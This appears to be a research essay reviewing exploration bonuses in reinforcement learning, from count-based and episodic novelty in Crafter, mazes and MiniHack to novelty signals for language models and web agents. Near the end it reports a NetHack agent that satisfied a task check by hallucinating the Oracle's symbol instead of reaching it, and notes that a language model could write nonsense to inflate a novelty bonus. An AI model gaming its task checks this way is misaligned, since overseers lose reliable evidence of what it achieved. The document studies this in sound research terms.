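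Recent results differ on how much a bonus helps in these games. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* trained agents in Craftax-Classic, a survival game much like Crafter, without any task reward. The paper's bonus is large when a network cannot predict which states will follow from the agent's current state and action. Agents with this bonus unlocked more achievements than agents with RND, ICM or the episodic bonus E3B. The paper describes it as an advantage that its bonus, unlike those of RND and ICM, does not eventually tend to zero.

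Exploration bonuses seem to matter less when the game supplies a task reward. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) trained agents in Craftax for a billion steps. Its method, RePPO, used no bonus for novelty or for random choices, yet it was competitive with versions of PPO and RND that used them.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) compared agents with people in Crafter. The people played for up to 20 minutes without instructions or a visible score. Adults explored better than both kinds of agent that learned only from an exploration bonus, and agents with a task reward beat the bonus-only agents on most measures. A novelty bonus therefore does not guarantee good exploration, even with an endless supply of new maps.

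### When every level is new

If a game generates each level afresh and the agent counts visits to whole screens, almost no screen recurs, so a lifelong count-based bonus stays close to its maximum. But the bonus carries almost no information, because it is the same wherever the agent goes.

A constant bonus can still affect behaviour if episodes can end early, because an agent that survives longer collects more of it. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze environment that shows this. The agent gets a new maze of 21 by 21 squares in every episode, and the episode ends if it walks into a wall. At every step, each wall square takes one of five colours at random. If 200 of the squares are wall, a maze has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible colourings.

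An agent with an RND bonus learned to avoid the walls but not to explore. It could collect the novelty bonus by stepping back and forth between two squares while the colours around it changed. This is the noisy-TV problem, except that the distracting changes occur throughout the world.

Ignoring the colours and counting only the agent's position is one remedy, but it can make the bonus fade too soon. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) tested position counts in a chain of rooms with lava for walls. They varied the number of different maps the agent could meet, from one to an endless supply. The lifelong bonus was 1/√n, where n was the number of visits to that position across all maps. The episodic bonus was 1 for the agent's first visit to a position in an episode and 0 after that.

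| Number of maps | What the bonus counts | Score with lifelong bonus | Score with episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Positions | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Endless | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Endless | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The lifelong bonus became almost useless after ten maps when it was based on position counts. Once the agent has stood in the top left corner 10,000 times, the bonus there is only 0.01 on every map, including maps the agent has never seen. If the next map's goal is in that corner, the bonus gives the agent almost no incentive to look there.

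Lifelong counts can fail in a generated world either because novelty never runs out or because it runs out too soon, depending on what the designer counts.

### Bonuses that start again each episode

An episodic bonus resets at the start of each episode, so it does not fade over training. The agent therefore has a reason to search each map thoroughly, however many maps it has already searched.

Episodic bonuses also have a weakness, which Henaff and colleagues illustrate with a world that stays the same in every episode. Several corridors lead away from the start, only one has a reward at the end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor offers the same number of first visits, so an episodic bonus gives the agent no reason to try a different one in the next episode. With ten corridors, the agent has a one in ten chance of settling on the right one. A lifelong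 bonus would gradually shrink in each corridor the agent visited, leading it to try the others. In a similar test, the lifelong bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10.

*Never Give Up* combines the two by multiplication:

i = i_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The episodic part works like a count-based bonus, but it replaces exact counts with similarity to what the agent has already seen in the episode:

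i_episodic = 1/(√ΣK + 0.001)

Here K measures how closely the current state resembles a remembered one, and the sum runs over the most similar memories. K is 1 for an identical state and about 0.001 for a state at a typical distance. If the agent checks ten memories, the bonus is about 0.32 when all ten are identical to the current state and about 9.9, roughly 30 times as much, when all ten are at a typical distance.

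The lifelong factor α comes from RND:

α = 1 + (error − average error)/standard deviation of the error

If a state's RND error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3, so the bonus is three times its episodic value. If the error is below average, the formula raises α to 1, so the bonus never falls below its episodic value, however familiar the state has become over the agent's lifetime.

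Badia and colleagues deliberately used a bonus that "does not vanish over time", and they write that it will always partly drive the learned policy. They also say that exploration is hard to turn off afterwards because the bonus is part of the agent's value estimates. They therefore trained one network to follow 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight from 0 to 0.3. A designer can switch off exploration by running the policy whose weight is 0.

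In the Atari game Pong, an agent with a single policy and a bonus weight of 0.3 scored −9.4 on average, which means it usually lost. When the agent had 32 policies, the one with zero bonus weight scored 19.6, close to the 20.9 the same base algorithm scored with no bonus.

The separation was imperfect. In Beam Rider, the zero-weight policy scored about 69,000, compared with 111,000 for the base algorithm. Badia and colleagues suggest that the policies interfere with one another because they share a network. If so, a lasting bonus can affect even a policy that never receives it.

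The lasting bonus also brought large gains. In Pitfall!, where RND had scored −3, the agent averaged 8,400 points. It explored 46 rooms per episode and had to cross 14 before it found any task reward. In many other games, policies with different bonus weights ended up behaving alike. This supports the optimists' claim that a plentiful task reward can outweigh a bonus, even one that never fades.

Henaff and colleagues also multiplied the two kinds of bonus, but without a minimum:

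i = (1 if this is the first visit in the episode, otherwise 0) × 1/√n

This product scored 0.83 on endless maps with position counts and 0.91 in the corridors, so it worked in both settings. It can also fade with repeated visits. If the agent has visited every position 10,000 times, crossing 50 squares of a new map earns 0.5, compared with 50 for the episodic bonus alone. It still works because the bonus for every square has shrunk by about the same amount, so new squares remain more attractive than those already crossed in the episode.

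Adding an episodic bonus to a lifelong one works less well than multiplying the two. As the lifelong part shrinks, the episodic part makes up more and more of the sum. On 16 tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small worlds built from NetHack's parts, adding the two gave no meaningful improvement over an episodic bonus alone. Multiplying them gave a large improvement when the lifelong part was RND or the related bonus NovelD.

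### How the representation decides when novelty runs out

The last row of the table of map scores comes from a test in which the agent counted the game's messages, such as "The door opens!", instead of positions. The supply of new maps was still endless, but the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 instead of 0.00. The game has far fewer messages than maps, and a message about an opening door means progress on every map. The bonus for uninformative messages could fade with repetition while the agent still learned that doors were worth opening.

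Badia and colleagues did something similar for the maze with flashing walls. They trained a network to guess from two consecutive screens which action the agent had taken between them. Wall colours do not help with that guess, so training did little to make the network represent them. When novelty was measured using this network's representations, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could before backtracking. With an untrained network, it behaved much like the RND agent.

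Language models show the opposite failure. A solution to a maths problem can run to 3,000 tokens. Even with only two options for each token, that allows more than 10⁹⁰⁰ different solutions, so exact text almost never repeats. In a preliminary trial, *CDE* instead grouped similar solutions and counted how often the model's answers fell into each group.

The trial summarised each question and answer as a list of numbers h, taken from inside the model. It multiplied h by a random matrix A and kept only the signs of the results:

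code = sign(Ah)

A code with k signs gives 2ᵏ possible cells. The bonus for an answer was proportional to 1/√n, where n was the number of earlier answers in the same cell. Most answers fell in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. *CDE* concludes that these summaries distinguish poorly between different lines of reasoning.

Each sign records which side of a random plane the summary lies on. If two summaries are 10° apart, a random plane separates them with probability 10/180, or about 6%. With 16 signs, such a pair shares a cell 40% of the time and differs by at most one sign 78% of the time. Two solutions that use different methods can therefore count as the same if their summaries point in similar directions.

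This kind of novelty could run out almost immediately, even though the space of possible answers is practically unlimited. The main GRPO experiments in *CDE* used 2,048 answers per training step, eight for each of 256 questions. If half of them fell into one cell, the bonus there would drop to about 3% of its starting value after a single step.

Hu and colleagues also use numerical summaries of text, but they measure the distance between answers instead of sorting them into cells. This preserves small differences that a code of signs would discard, which may be one reason their bonus remained useful throughout training, though they did not test this explanation.

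*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) applied an RND-style bonus to language models and found that rewarding novelty at every token severely degraded performance, so its method gives one novelty reward for the whole answer.

Even people can exhaust a generated world if the researcher describes it coarsely enough. Lidayan and colleagues defined a state in Crafter by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying, and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. They ignored details such as where the trees stood. They then measured the total information from trying an action N times in a state as

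ln(1 + N)

so the first try adds 0.69 and the hundredth adds 0.01. People's information gain per episode fell as they used up the most accessible discoveries, even though every episode had a new map. Measured by exact screens, it might hardly have fallen.

The growing-world calculation assumes that the number of states keeps rising with the number of steps. These experiments show that whether it does depends partly on what the designer has the agent count. In the same endless series of maps, an agent that counts screens can keep finding new states forever, while one that counts positions may find very few. The pessimists are therefore right about open worlds only when new places keep counting as new under the bonus.

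### Learning progress and endless trivial tasks

A bonus for learning progress is a natural candidate for open worlds because it should not reward the agent for observing random noise or things it has already mastered. But it can still reward the agent for learning things that are easy to learn and not worth knowing, such as the layout of another empty cave, and a large world contains an endless supply of them.

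Suppose learning cave layouts earns a bonus of 0.1 per step for as long as the agent continues. Learning to make tools earns nothing for 500 steps, while the agent gathers materials and fails, and then earns 1 per step for the next 500. Over 1,000 steps, tools bring 500 units of progress and caves bring 100. But with a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of caves is worth

0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10

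while learning to make tools and then returning to the caves is worth only about 0.65. An agent that maximised this bonus would never start on tools. As with Byrnes's example of Rule 110, making the bonus more robust to noise would not help.

Lidayan and colleagues found that people with higher information gain did not explore Crafter significantly better. They suggest this may be because a player can gain plenty of information by trying many actions in every state, even though most of those actions do nothing. People did better when they visited a wider variety of states or had more influence over what happened next (empowerment).

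Rewarding variety or influence instead can also go wrong. In a three-state example from Viteri and colleagues, one action would reveal an unknown fact about the world, but every policy that maximises the variety of states visited chooses a random, uninformative state and stays there. Their earlier alarm machine example shows that rewarding influence, through an empowerment bonus, can favour a display that is responsive but uninformative.

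Another approach is to use human ideas of what is interesting. OMNI, a 2023 method by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to pick out tasks that are both learnable and interesting. People have written much more about making tools than about the layouts of empty caves, so a language model can probably identify which matters more.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a related NetHack experiment by Klissarov and colleagues (2024). They used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress to train a second model to score game states, then rewarded the agent with those scores. In one task, the agent was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle. Instead, it took a drug that made it hallucinate, and the Oracle's symbol appeared beside it. The game's success check tested only for the symbol, so it counted the task as complete.

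The flaw was in the check for the task, not in the bonus. But Klissarov and colleagues speculated that their bonus had made the agent better at exploring and so exposed it to rarer parts of the game. A bonus that improves exploration can therefore help an agent find mistakes in its task reward.

### How current agents explore

Most reinforcement learning for language models does not use novelty bonuses. Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey says that exploration comes mainly from the randomness with which a model chooses each token, sometimes with a bonus for keeping those choices random. They list six methods that reward novelty, uncertainty or confidence, including CDE and MERCI, and report that nobody has compared them on a shared benchmark. They also ask what should count as novelty for a language model. If improbable tokens count, a model can raise its bonus by writing nonsense.

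Language models that play open-world games may not need a bonus either. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains a language agent in NetHack, where the environment's reward is the change in the game's score at each step. The paper evaluates the agent partly by a separate measure of progress, based on games played by people, because a higher score does not always mean the player is closer to winning.

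In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to seek novelty in web applications, including shops, travel sites and social networks. A step counts as novel if it makes the application run code that no earlier step had run. Going back to the start page does not reset the record of which code has run.

They first had a general-purpose language model explore 86 applications. They kept each episode up to its last novel step and trained their own model to imitate what remained. The novelty signal therefore selected the training examples and was not a bonus in reinforcement learning. They then gave the model and several other agents 50 steps in each of ten unfamiliar applications:

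| Agent | What it remembers | Average number of novel steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with screenshots | Full history | 20.9 |
| Tian and colleagues' agent | Compressed history | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text only | Full history | 19.9 |
| MAI-UI | History, reformatted for each model | 8.4 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | Recent steps and notes | 5.9 |

Gemini did about as well as Tian and colleagues' own agent, even though they did not train it to explore. This fits Branwen's prediction that curiosity drives will become unnecessary as models grow. But Gemini, at least in its text-only version, had its past rewards in its prompt, so it could see which actions had led to something new. The comparison also cannot show whether Google used novelty bonuses when it trained Gemini.

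Memory may have mattered more than any drive. Tian and colleagues think the two weakest agents stalled because they discarded parts of their history and so could not tell what they had already tried. Their agent compresses each past step into a single vector and used about 2,100 tokens per step, compared with 46,500 for Gemini with screenshots.

Language models that explore well in this test may not explore well in general. Tian and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Engländer and colleagues in which agents found unexpected information relevant to their task but usually failed to act on it.

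The code-based signal is also bounded, even though the web's content is not. A social network can show new posts forever, but it displays them with the same code. Each piece of code can count as new only once, so an application cannot produce more novel steps than it has pieces of code. Every agent's discoveries levelled off early on the video site Youku and the lifestyle app Keep, but Tian and colleagues' agent kept finding new code throughout on Expedia and the shopping app Temu.

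But the supply starts again with each new application, and the agent's exploratory behaviour carried over to applications it had never seen. The agent had no task in those applications, so the test does not show whether it would give up task reward to keep exploring.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, offer an alternative to rewarding novelty. They study agents that move through a series of environments, build a simplified model of each one, and keep a library of useful concepts for the next. They call this continual model construction. The agent judges a new concept by what it would allow the agent to do, not by how much information it provides. When a language model proposes the concepts, the agent estimates the value of each as

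q × Σ(success rate with the concept − success rate without it) − λ × cost

where q is the estimated chance that the concept is valid, and λ sets how much weight its cost gets. The sum runs over goals that the agent cannot currently achieve but might achieve with the concept.

For example, suppose an agent in a maze considers the concept of a locked door. The concept is 90% likely to be valid and would raise the success rate on three blocked goals from 0 to 80%. If its weighted cost is 0.5, its value is

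0.9 × 3 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.66

and the agent keeps it, provided its successes prove reliable. A concept for the changing colour of the walls would unlock no goals, so its value would be −0.5 and the agent would discard it.

Dai and colleagues report that this approach produced smaller libraries in a planning task, and that these libraries transferred better to new tasks than those from the comparison methods. The benefits disappeared when they removed the rule for choosing concepts.

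They also tested 70 people on a puzzle about cause and effect, where participants could observe objects in coarse, medium or fine detail. Participants chose medium detail most often, and those who chose it more often achieved more goals. The usefulness of each level of detail for reaching goals predicted their choices better than information gain did. In this puzzle, at least, people seemed to value information mainly for helping them reach their goals, unlike the people who risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked.

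An agent that used this rule would stop adding concepts once they no longer helped it reach any goal, no matter how much of the world it had not seen. If it kept getting new goals, it might keep learning indefinitely without a novelty bonus.
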